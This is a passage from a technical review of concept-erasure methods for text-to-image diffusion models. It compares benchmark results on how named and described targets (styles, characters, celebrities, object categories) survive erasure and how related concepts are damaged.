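The prompts in EraseEval had to work on the original model, so its results don't show how often a description brings back a style in general. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) asked ChatGPT for five short and five long descriptions of each of 40 styles and used them all, with 30 images per prompt. One description of Van Gogh's style mentions Arles, starry nights, sunflowers and impasto brushwork.

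They report the percentage of images in which a classifier didn't find the target. The first three columns below show 100 minus that figure, which is the percentage in which it did. The last column shows the percentage of images in which the classifier found a similar style when the prompt asked for that style.

| Model | Name | Short description | Long description | Similar style kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
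| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.8% | 18.6% | 10.9% | 68.7% |
| AC | 13.6% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| MACE | 3.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 58.1% |
| UCE | 4.7% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 30.2% |
| ESD | 1.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 20.0% |

After erasure, the style appears in at most 13.5% of the images generated from descriptions. This low rate alone doesn't show that erasure works well on descriptions, because the unedited model in the first row rarely produces the style from them either. ESD removes 97% of the recognisable images that the name used to produce, but about 65% of those that a short description produced. MACE removes 95% and 38%, respectively.

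This agrees with EraseEval more than it first appears to. Most descriptions don't bring back the style in any model, but when one does, the erasure often fails to stop it. The classifier may have wrongly detected the style in some of the remaining images, which would make the methods look worse than they are.

The last column shows how each method affects similar styles. ESD leaves the least of the target in the images from descriptions but does the most damage to similar styles, while MACE preserves most of those styles but leaves more of the target. AC does poorly on both, so the trade-off isn't strict. But no method in the table removes most of what the descriptions evoke while keeping at least half of the model's ability to draw similar styles.

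### "Video game plumber"

Cartoon characters are easier to evoke. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that prompting image models with "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They tested 50 characters, mainly on the open model Playground v2.5, and counted how many GPT-4V recognised in the images. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of 200 sampled images.

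To find effective prompts, the researchers first had GPT-4 write 50 keywords and 100 descriptions for each character. The descriptions were about 60 words long and did not use the character's name. The researchers then ranked the keywords in three ways: by how similar their embeddings were to the name's, by how often they appeared with the name in a large collection of text or captions, and by the order in which a language model listed them. They ranked the descriptions by embedding similarity only.

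The characters' names produced about 30 of the 50 characters. The descriptions produced 21 in one experiment and about 24 in another. Five keywords produced about 20 when He and colleagues chose the words that appeared most often with the name in LAION's image captions. Keywords from LAION mostly worked better than keywords from text without images. This supports the training-data explanation, since an image model can learn from captions that plumbers in video games look like Mario. However, it is only a correlation, and ranking by raw counts also favours common words.

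Embedding similarity also predicted which descriptions worked. The description closest to each name produced 24 characters, and the most distant one produced 16. (The appendix gives 26 instead of 24.)

The model drew only 8 of the 50 characters when one random letter of each name was replaced, and only one when three were replaced. Five ordinary words can therefore be a better prompt for a character than its misspelled name.

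He and colleagues tried to suppress the characters during sampling, without editing any weights. They had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt to describe a different character, added a negative prompt, or did both. The table shows how many of the 50 characters were recognised when the user's prompt was the character's name.

| Negative prompt | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
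| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting alone leaves almost half of the characters, partly because the rewritten prompts can contain the very words that evoke them. The rewrites that failed contained on average 0.67 of a character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded. The combination in the last row also worked on three other image models, leaving two to five characters, but VideoFusion, a video model, still produced 11.

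Using a character's name as a negative prompt also helps when the prompt describes the character without the name. It reduced the number of characters recalled by descriptions from 21 to about 10. So the model connects the name and the description with much the same visual content, unlike the word "watermark" and actual watermarks, but the negative prompt still leaves about half of the characters.

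To use this defence, a system has to identify which character a description will produce. He and colleagues found that a language model could recognise about 94% of descriptions of copyrighted characters while wrongly flagging 3% of ordinary prompts. That test compared detailed descriptions with prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright problems. A short generic prompt like "video game plumber" falls between the two and would probably be harder to classify.

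How often a description produces the character also depends on who writes it. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, tested the same 50 characters with new descriptions of about 50 words. On Playground v2.5, the names produced 39 of the characters and the descriptions produced 13. Some of the descriptions were wrong. GPT-4, for example, described Mario as having a blue cap.

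### Landmarks and famous faces

ImplicitBench, the source of some EraseEval prompts, tests whether unedited models can depict a subject from a description alone. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe landmarks, celebrities and other targets without naming them, then generated four images per prompt with each of six models. GPT-4 described the Eiffel Tower as "an iconic iron lattice tower" in France that symbolises the romance of Paris.

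The models drew the right landmark for 80% to 92% of the prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model used in most erasure experiments, was right for 83%. An edit that breaks only the link between "Eiffel Tower" and the tower would therefore leave many other ways to prompt an image of it, although Yang and colleagues didn't test any edited models.

The models recalled faces less reliably. A face-recognition program compared each generated face with five real photographs of the person. Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded for 71% of the actors and 61% of the politicians, but only 33% of the poets and 25% of the musicians. Across the models, people with more search-engine results were easier to recall, perhaps because more of the training images show them. This may explain why several methods in EraseEval failed on Donald Trump but not on Shinzo Abe.

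Wei and colleagues got very different results for celebrities. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the right person in only 4% of images from short descriptions and 7.5% from long ones. Their classifier had to pick the right face out of 2,300, which is probably a stricter test than comparing two faces. The descriptions in ImplicitBench also give biographical facts that identify one person, such as having been the 16th president of the United States. An erasure that scores 98% on Wei and colleagues' celebrity descriptions has therefore achieved very little, since the unedited model would already score at least 92%.

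### Tests on newer models

The models in these two 2024 studies are now old, but newer ones can still produce a recognisable character from a description. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in March 2026, including Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Its 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and logos. When the prompt described the target without naming it, the models refused only 7% to 8% of requests on average, and 27% to 28% of requests led to an image with a recognisable character, person or logo.

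Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and nearly all of those that didn't involve logos. Their filters thus react strongly to names, as most erasure methods do. Recognisable content appeared 1.7 times as often for the more popular targets, and fame also mattered in ImplicitBench.

The 27% to 28% figure is approximate because the detector was inaccurate. In a trial on 14,809 labelled images, it was right 67.7% of the time. That accuracy and its F1 score of 71.3% together imply that it flagged almost half of the images that didn't show the target. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, where it flagged less than a third of the results. Some of the apparent errors in the trial may have come from images that showed a different character or logo, since the detector looked for any of them.

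These figures measure what the models associate with a description and what their filters let through, not how well erasure would work on the same models. Researchers have started to include such descriptions in tests of character removal. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) uses prompts such as "A famous mouse character from an old American animation". Tests of style erasure can still miss styles that a model reproduces without the artist's name. The prompts in *ActErase* (2026) combine a painting's title with the artist's name, as in "Starnight, Van Gogh", so a method could pass by reacting to the name even if the model still produces Van Gogh's style when given only the title.

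### How far a target extends

Whether these results count as failures depends on what the target was supposed to include. Someone who asks for "a painting of starry night" may want Van Gogh's picture or any night sky with stars. If erasing Van Gogh's style also makes the model worse at painting night skies, the erasure has removed more than its target.

Researchers differ on whether describing a character without naming it is a legitimate request or an attempt to evade a safeguard. *Test-Time Scaling* treats the prompt about the famous mouse as an adversarial way to get a character that should be gone. *InGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail for image models and tests it under a policy that allows "a round blue robot animal without ears", even though this sounds a lot like the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon. The policy also allows requests for Doraemon's companion Nobita, whose name would be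 an obvious word to block if one wanted to make Doraemon hard to generate. Hoag and colleagues use their prompts without names to represent both people who get a character by accident and people trying to get around a filter.

The two policies are compatible if one judges the request and the image separately. A user can legitimately ask for a video game plumber, and the model can draw a plumber who isn't Mario. This is how He and colleagues evaluate their defences. They count the recognisable characters and check that the image still shows the general thing the user asked for, such as a cartoon mouse. With both defences, the score for matching the general request stayed about the same or rose slightly.

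Chiba-Okabe and Su offer a way to measure when an image is more specific than the request. They define the originality of a creation $c$, relative to a prompt $x$, as

$$\text{Originality}(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[d(c,y)],$$

the average distance $d$ between $c$ and the things $y$ that fit the prompt. Mario is far from the typical "mustachioed character", so he is highly original relative to that prompt, and a model that draws him has added a great deal that the user didn't ask for. Copyright law makes a similar distinction, since it generally doesn't protect features that are standard in a genre. A moustache is free for anyone to use, but Mario's combination of moustache, red cap, blue overalls and white gloves may not be.

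One method generates 20 images from rewritten prompts and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Combined with prompt rewriting and negative prompts, it reduced the number of characters that descriptions could recall from about 13 to zero on two of three models, but rewriting and negative prompts alone had already reduced that number to about one.

The method's weakness is that its samples come from an image model with the same associations. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" is strongly associated with Mario. If most samples for a prompt show Mario, he counts as the most generic result and the method will choose him. Rewriting the prompt first is meant to avoid this.

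A detailed description is harder to satisfy with a different character. If the user lists the cap, the overalls and the gloves, any image that follows the prompt closely will look like Mario. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) has the model use different colours and "fantastical clothing" to make the result legally distinct. The user then gets a character, but not the one they described. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to protect Nintendo's rights, but a measure that only checks for a plumber can miss how far the image departs from the user's description.

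Some descriptions fit only one thing. "The 16th president of the United States" can only mean Lincoln, whereas a model that has unlearned the Eiffel Tower can still draw Notre-Dame or the Louvre for "a landmark of Paris". If the aim is to stop a model from producing a living person's face, the erasure has to cover descriptions that identify that person, because the harm is the same whether or not the prompt contains the name. If it covers only the name, users could still get the face by typing the person's job title.

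Titles are the hardest case because *The Starry Night* is a specific painting, but "starry night" is also an ordinary phrase. A model could respond to the ordinary phrase by painting a night sky in another style, but it can't reproduce the painting without Van Gogh's style. Whether it should still reproduce the painting depends on why someone wanted to erase the style.

There is little reason to erase Van Gogh from a model, since he died in 1890 and his paintings are in the public domain. He et al. based their rewriting instructions on what appears to be the system prompt of OpenAI's DALL·E, which rules out imitating artists whose latest work is from after 1912, such as Picasso, but explicitly allows prompts that name Van Gogh. Van Gogh is a convenient test case because models have learned his style so well, but for the same reason, results for him may exaggerate the problem for living artists.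 Few people know Greg Rutkowski's paintings by title, and GPT-4o apparently couldn't evoke his style in five attempts without using his name. Erasing the name of an artist like Rutkowski may remove most of the practical ways to get the style, though one handwritten prompt is thin evidence for that.

Mickey Mouse raises the same difficulty within a single character. According to He and colleagues, the earliest version, from *Steamboat Willie*, is in the public domain, while the better-known later design was still protected when they wrote. "A famous mouse character from an old American animation" describes the early version at least as well as the later one. *Test-Time Scaling* uses a language model to check whether an image shows the copyrighted character, giving the model only the character's name, so it could count a drawing of the 1928 version as a failure even though anyone in the United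 States is free to copy that version.

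## Erasing a category: subtypes that survive and siblings that are lost

It is easier to tell what an erasure should remove and what it should leave when the target is a whole category rather than a single character. People can disagree about whether the 1928 mouse belongs to the target "Mickey Mouse", but a car is plainly a vehicle and a traffic light plainly isn't. Erasing "vehicle" should also remove subtypes such as cars and bicycles, while erasing "cup" should leave siblings such as wine glasses. Most methods fail to remove some subtypes and also lose some siblings, often in the same edited model.

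### Cars after "vehicle"

Saha and colleagues measured these errors with the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), which covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. A prompt can give an object a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), or leave any of these out. Each object therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056.

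For the target "cup", the erase set (the concepts to remove) contains "cup" and its 63 variants, such as "large blue rubber cup". The preserve set contains the other 78 objects, including the wine glass and the bowl, with all their variants. For "vehicle", the erase set covers eight objects, including bicycles and boats, and therefore contains more than 500 prompts.

They applied six methods (UCE, ESD, MACE, SPM, RECE and AdvUnlearn) to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. RECE extends UCE by searching for embeddings that still bring the target back and removing those too. AdvUnlearn trains the model much as ESD does, but against prompts that an algorithm has optimised to recover the target. CLIP classified the images, and three models that answer questions about pictures gave similar results.

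The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognised a category after each method had erased the category's name. The prompts named subtypes of the category.

| Erased category | Unedited model | Lowest of the six methods | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6 | 95.4 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Outdoor | 91.0 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
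| Food | 94.3 | 87.9 | 93.8 |
| Appliance | 91.0 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| Sports | 88.3 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| Electronic | 86.0 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Accessory | 91.7 | 75.4 | 81.6 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4 | 62.2 |

In seven of the 11 categories, every method left at least 80%. (Saha and colleagues give both six and eight as the number of such categories, but their figures show seven.) All six methods stopped the model from drawing food in response to "food", but it still drew a pizza for "a large pizza" after each of them. After UCE erased "animal", prompts for particular animals produced recognisable animals slightly more often than before.

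Kitchen and indoor objects are the exceptions, and Saha and colleagues don't explain why. Both names are odd targets because they describe where forks or teddy bears are found rather than what kind of object they are. Perhaps the edits removed kitchens from the background, so CLIP no longer labeled a picture "kitchen" even if it still had a fork in it. For the clearest categories (vehicles, furniture, animals, food and appliances), at least 87.8% survived, so including the kitchen and indoor categories makes the methods look better than they are.

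Erasing a single object works much better. On average, between 23% and 34% of the images for an erased object and its variants still showed it, compared with 93% before erasure. Many of these failures came from the variants. For example, all the methods could erase "bird", but the models still drew a bird when the prompt asked for a red one.

Some objects also seem much easier to erase than others, partly because the original model drew them less reliably. It produced recognisable forks, beds and toasters, the three easiest to erase, in only 37% to 38% of images, compared with 95% to 97% for cars, couches and teddy bears, the three hardest. After erasure with UCE, forks were still recognisable in 9.5% of images and cars in 34.5%. The gap is smaller relative to the original rates, of which UCE left 25% for forks and 36% for cars.

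### Wine glasses after "cup"

The same edited models also lost much of what they should have kept. The next table again shows the percentage of images in which CLIP detected the object, averaged over targets.

| Method | Should have gone | Should have stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
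| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

Removing less of the target does not always mean preserving more of the other concepts. UCE preserves the most and RECE removes the most, but SPM does worst at both.

The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. After "cup" was erased with the four methods Saha and colleagues report for this example, the models drew a cup in fewer than 10% of images. They drew a wine glass in 41% to 47%, down from 91%. When "blue couch" was erased, the models also lost the blue chair, and when "green broccoli" was erased, they lost the green handbag, which shares only its colour with broccoli. Erasing "large bed" even affected "red clock", which shares no words with it.

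Even when an erased object disappears, its adjective can end up on something else, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. They erased one of two objects in prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". With the bench erased, the bird came out wooden. In the unedited model, the second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%. The word "wooden" is still in the prompt, and the attention maps show its influence moving from where the bench would have been to the bird. Saha and colleagues report that sizes leak most, but they already did before erasure. Colours show the largest average increase, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

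### Kittens and lynxes

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, EraseBench, which tests subtypes and siblings of the same target side by side. A language model suggested the related concepts, and people removed any that image models couldn't draw well in the first place. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt, and CLIP again checks the images.

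Erasing "cat" should also remove kittens, tabbies and British Shorthairs but leave lynxes, tigers and panthers intact. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised what the prompt asked for.

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
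| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 77 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

AdvUnlearn removes four fifths of the cats but leaves 87% of the kittens, a higher share than it leaves of the lynxes. MACE leaves 45% of the British Shorthairs and 45% of the panthers. Receler, which adds small trained "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers, is the only method that removes nearly all the domestic cats, but it also removes most of the wild ones.

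Receler does better on other targets. On average across ten objects, it left 20% of the subtypes and 65% of the siblings, while MACE left 38% and 66%. UCE left 68% of the subtypes but also 83% of the siblings, almost as many as the unedited model drew.

A drop of a few points for one animal doesn't mean much, because some of the individual scores are odd. The unedited model scored 37% for "goat" but 98% for "Nubian goat", probably because CLIP labelled many pictures of ordinary goats as a breed. When three of the methods tried to erase "seal", its score rose from 53% to between 67% and 74%. The larger changes are harder to dismiss. When UCE erased "goat", the score for sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while 70% of the Nubian goats survived.

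EraseBench and SEE differ on how far the damage spreads. In EraseBench, the model still drew houses and hot air balloons correctly every time after each method erased "cat". SEE's losses are too large to come only from close siblings. The kitchen category has six objects besides the cup, and if all six had vanished and nothing else had changed, the average for the preserve set would have fallen from 92% to about 85%. The reported averages are between 53% and 67%. SEE's prompts may be more fragile, since few training images show anything like a "small red wooden giraffe", or the averages may give extra weight to close neighbours. SEE is therefore better evidence that erasure damages siblings than of how much it harms the model as a whole.

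### Why similarity doesn't mark the border

Both errors follow from the linear edit described earlier. In the invented example, "kitten" and "lynx" shifted equally far because they were equally similar to "cat". The measured results for UCE are close to this. It left 73% of the kittens and 73% of the lynxes, with the lynx figure taken relative to the 94% that the original model could draw.

Suppose that an edit affects a prompt more strongly the closer its embedding lies to the target's embedding $c$. Then some strength of edit can remove the whole erase set $\mathcal{E}$ and spare the whole preserve set $\mathcal{P}$ only if

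$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{E}} \cos(x, c) \;>\; \max_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \cos(y, c).$$

For an edit to remove every subtype and keep every sibling, each subtype has to be closer to the target than any sibling is. If one breed of cat is farther from "cat" than the lynx is, a weak edit leaves the breed, a strong edit removes the lynx, and some edits of intermediate strength do both.

Categories are likely to fail this condition because CLIP learned its embeddings from captions, and captions don't follow a taxonomy. People caption a picture of a car with "car", rarely "vehicle", and they mention cars and traffic lights in the same caption. The broader the category, the farther its name tends to be from the words people use for its members. This would explain why far more subtypes survive in SEE, where the targets are words like "food", than in EraseBench, with targets like "cat" and "bee".

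Saha and colleagues plotted their results against embedding similarity and found the expected pattern. Prompts that should have stopped working survived most often when they were far from the target, and prompts that should have kept working failed most often when they were close to it. ESD and AdvUnlearn, which train the model instead of solving a formula, showed the same pattern as UCE. So the problem doesn't depend on the edit being linear, and one would expect it from any method that starts from the name and extends the edit to whatever the model treats as similar.

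If similarity is the problem, a method that looks up the subtypes in a reference work should do better. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The method, HGSS, searches each prompt for words that WordNet lists under the target, such as "poodle" under "mammal", and subtracts their meaning from the prompt's embeddings without changing the model's weights. An extra rule stops it from treating a baseball bat as the animal and erasing it.

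With HGSS, an average of 10.0% of the images in SEE's test of category names still showed the category, compared with 81% to 84% for the six methods above. Some of that improvement doesn't come from WordNet, because the older method that HGSS builds on, which chooses words by CLIP similarity, already left only 29.5%. The older method also preserved only about 31% of the concepts that should have stayed, and HGSS preserved 30%. Dai and colleagues caution that these two figures aren't directly comparable with the 53% to 67% in SEE, because the preserve set was constructed differently. But if they are even roughly comparable, both methods remove more subtypes partly by removing more of everything. Adding the WordNet lookup alone reduced the surviving subtypes to 12.2% and the preserved concepts to 21.4%. A second step, which ties adjectives to the nouns that should stay, brought the preserved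 concepts back to 30%.

A dictionary's categories may also differ from the ones the user wants. WordNet lists the lynx under "cat", as a kind of wildcat, so HGSS would probably erase it along with the tabby. That might be correct zoologically, but EraseBench would count it as an error. WordNet also doesn't list teddy bears under "indoor", which may partly explain why indoor objects survived HGSS more often than objects in any other category (25%). Dai and colleagues attribute the high survival rate to the many compound nouns in that category.

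### Erasing the members one after another

Another remedy is to erase the variants as well as the name. Saha and colleagues did this for objects such as couches and teddy bears, erasing the whole set of prompts either in a single edit or one at a time, with each new edit applied to the already edited model. Erasing one prompt at a time left much less of the target. The models still generated couches and teddy bears after the single edit. After the sequential edits, none generated a teddy bear, and only the models edited with RECE and MACE still generated something like a couch.

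This result is surprising for methods like UCE. A formula that solves for all 64 prompts together should come at least as close to the desired outputs as one that takes them in turn, provided the penalty for changing the matrix is small. With a large penalty, taking them in turn has an advantage because each step measures the change from the latest matrix instead of the original, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Methods that train the model may benefit because, if every step uses the normal settings, 64 steps give the model 64 times as much training.

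Under either explanation, we would also expect more damage to other concepts, because the model ends up farther from the original. Saha and colleagues report only how much of the target was left, so we can't tell whether erasing step by step is better or just stronger. The step-by-step version also takes 64 edits to cover three sizes, three colours and three materials, and a user's prompt can contain any adjective.

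Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept jointly with its paraphrases removed it more thoroughly than erasing it alone. Joint erasure also distorted pictures of related things less, with an average quality score of 78.3 compared with 71.9. Adding unrelated concepts to the erasure gave no such benefit (71.4).

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) likewise groups related concepts under a broader term and erases each group jointly. This left 5.8% of the erased concepts recognisable, compared with 6.0% without grouping. The main benefit of grouping was that it needed only a quarter as many added parameters.

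### Which siblings suffer

If damage always fell on the most similar concepts, a developer could predict it before editing the model. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) tested whether it does, on a much larger scale than earlier work. They used three methods to erase each of 100 famous people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4, producing 900 edited models. Each model then generated four images of every member of its group, which made 360,000 images across all the models. *I-CARE* calls damage to concepts that should have been kept "interference". No member of a group is a subtype of another, so the experiment tests for lost siblings but not for surviving subtypes.

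They compared the damage with four measures of similarity, based on the names, the images, the model's internal activations and a list of known attributes. No measure predicted the damage reliably across groups and methods. One of the clearer correlations they report was −0.278, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in damage.

Similarity is more useful for predicting which concept is most likely to be damaged. With SPARE, a method that trains the model to draw a replacement for the target, the scene most similar to the target was among the five worst affected in 56 out of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. Similarity predicted damage less well for people and dog breeds, and with a third method, MUNBa, it was barely better than chance overall. MUNBa also did by far the most damage, and UCE did the least.

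Erasing one concept can damage others unevenly. When UCE erased the giant schnauzer, the four other breeds damaged most were the four most similar to it. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the Bouvier des Flandres, lost more than the schnauzer did. The edited model still drew a large dog for "giant schnauzer", but without the beard and eyebrows. When SPARE erased George W. Bush, pictures of Tony Blair deteriorated while those of Arnold Schwarzenegger stayed intact. Bush and Blair don't look much alike, but they were in office at the same time, so many captions probably mention both.

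In 2.7% of cases, Benitez Pereira and colleagues found the opposite effect, with similar concepts improving slightly after erasure. They call this "constructive interference" but acknowledge it may be a statistical accident, which seems likely. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce a significant correlation in that direction in about 2.5% of tests, and they ran four tests per case.

The weak correlations may understate how predictable the damage is. For people and scenes, a programming mistake gave the "before" and "after" images different random seeds, so the two differed even where the erasure had changed nothing. With only four images per concept, this adds a lot of noise. The dog breeds didn't have this problem, yet the damage to them was no easier to predict with SPARE, so the mistake probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlations.

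The set of images used to protect other concepts during training also matters. When SPARE erased "football field" with no sports scenes in this set, the CLIP score for indoor basketball courts fell by 15.5 points. When the set contained only sports scenes, including the basketball court, the score fell by 0.1, and the football field disappeared just as thoroughly. But when Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the protected set, the erased cat gradually came back. The basketball result comes from a single target, so it doesn't show that siblings can usually be protected without weakening the erasure.

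### Whether both errors are avoidable

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can avoid both errors completely, because related concepts share part of the model's internal representation. They tested 13 methods on five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table shows six of the methods. The first column gives the percentage of images that lacked the target when the prompt named it. The other two show how well the edited model drew neighbours and unrelated concepts, with the original model set to 100.

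| Method | Target removed | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which changes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest. STEREO, which trains against attempts to recover the target, removed nearly all of the target but also most of the neighbours. As in EraseBench, most methods hardly affected unrelated concepts.

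To explain this, Wang and colleagues recorded the activations in one cross-attention layer for many prompts. Each concept then occupies a region in the space of possible activations. They write $\kappa$ for the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, and estimate it at 0.89 for dogs, 0.77 for cats and only 0.27 for castles. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the damage:

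$$\gamma \;\ge\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, of still producing the target, and $\gamma$ is the average distance the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The constant $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing the target can change as the activations move. The argument is that a thorough erasure has to move every activation in the target's region, including the part shared with other concepts, by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

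That last step needs a further assumption, because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Suppose a model can generate 1,000 other concepts and the target overlaps completely with just one of them. Then $\kappa$ is 1, but an edit could leave the other 999 unchanged, and the average damage could be tiny.

It also matters which neighbours make up the overlap. Wang and colleagues list puppies and labradors as examples for dogs, but both are dogs, so a perfect erasure of "dog" would remove them and score close to zero for neighbours kept. STEREO's score of 1.8 for dogs looks like severe damage in their results, but much of it may be correct erasure. For horses, mares alone give an overlap of 0.78, ponies raise it to 0.81, and five more neighbours add nothing, so the figure would be the same whether or not horses overlapped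 with donkeys.

The theorem's assumptions imply that two prompts with identical activations are equally likely to produce the target, so if one always produces a cat, the other does too. A "kitten" prompt may always produce a cat, but a "lynx" prompt doesn't. Exact overlap therefore mostly concerns subtypes, which should be erased anyway. Siblings count only because the definition of $\kappa$ also includes activations that are close but not identical. The theorem supports the claim that siblings are at risk better than the claim that losing them is unavoidable.

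These tests still show siblings being lost. Castles' listed neighbours are all siblings or near-synonyms, such as palaces and fortresses, and STEREO kept just 32% of them. It also ruined donkeys when it erased horses. But the link with $\kappa$ is weaker than the first five targets suggest, since four of them are animals with similar values of $\kappa$ and the trend depends heavily on the castle. Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83. Across these, the average share of neighbours that four methods kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

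Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but newer models can also lose siblings and subtypes. When Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase dogs, cats and castles from FLUX, the edited models kept only 36% to 41% of neighbouring concepts, but 95% to 99% of unrelated ones.

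## Erasing a family by describing its members

A developer can control how far an erasure spreads by listing in advance what belongs to the target and what doesn't, instead of relying on similarity. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, using lists from language models, encyclopedia titles or graphs of related words.

In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured how badly similarity does the job alone. They took 15 expressions for a dog and 15 other animals, and computed the cosine between the CLIP embedding of each one and that of "dog". These are six of the 30:

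| Expression | Cosine to "dog" | Should it go? |
|---|---|---|
| "pet dog" | 0.920 | yes |
| "cat" | 0.912 | no |
| "pig" | 0.891 | no |
| "guide dog" | 0.855 | yes |
| "hound" | 0.838 | yes |
| "jackal" | 0.776 | no |

Eleven of the 15 expressions for a dog have a lower cosine similarity to "dog" than "cat" does. An edit whose effect increases with this similarity would therefore affect cats more than guide dogs.

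### Two lists in one loss

CRCE extends ESD-x, the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers. For each target, OpenAI's o1 model generates 15 expressions that should be erased along with it and 15 close concepts that should be kept. It also gives each entry a certainty level from "very high" to "very low", which becomes a weight $C$ of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. CRCE trains on ten entries from each list and holds out the other five for testing.

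Write $g$ for the prediction that ESD trains the target's name $c$ toward. Leaving out the noisy image, the new loss is

$$\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) - g\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a} C_a\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(a) - g\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} C_b\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(b) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(b)\|^2.$$

The first sum runs over $M$ expressions to erase and maps each to the same target as the name. The second runs over $N$ concepts to keep and holds the prediction for each close to the original model's. The program draws new entries at every step, normally five to erase and three to keep.

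For "horse", the list to erase contains mare and stallion (very high), colt, filly and equine (high), pony, racehorse and draft horse (normal), and steed and war horse (low). The list to keep runs from mule and zebra (high) down to sheep and reindeer (very low). Suppose one step draws mare, colt, pony, draft horse and war horse, along with mule, bull and sheep. Write $E$ for the squared distance from $g$ and $D$ for the squared change from the original model. The loss at that step is

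$$\begin{aligned}E(\text{horse}) &+ 0.20E(\text{mare}) + 0.16E(\text{colt}) + 0.12E(\text{pony}) + 0.12E(\text{draft horse}) + 0.08E(\text{war horse})\\ &+ 0.27D(\text{mule}) + 0.20D(\text{bull}) + 0.07D(\text{sheep}).\end{aligned}$$

Averaged over many steps, each entry's weight is a tenth of its certainty. The name has a weight of 1, while the ten expressions to erase have a total weight of 0.7 and the ten concepts to keep have a total of 0.5.

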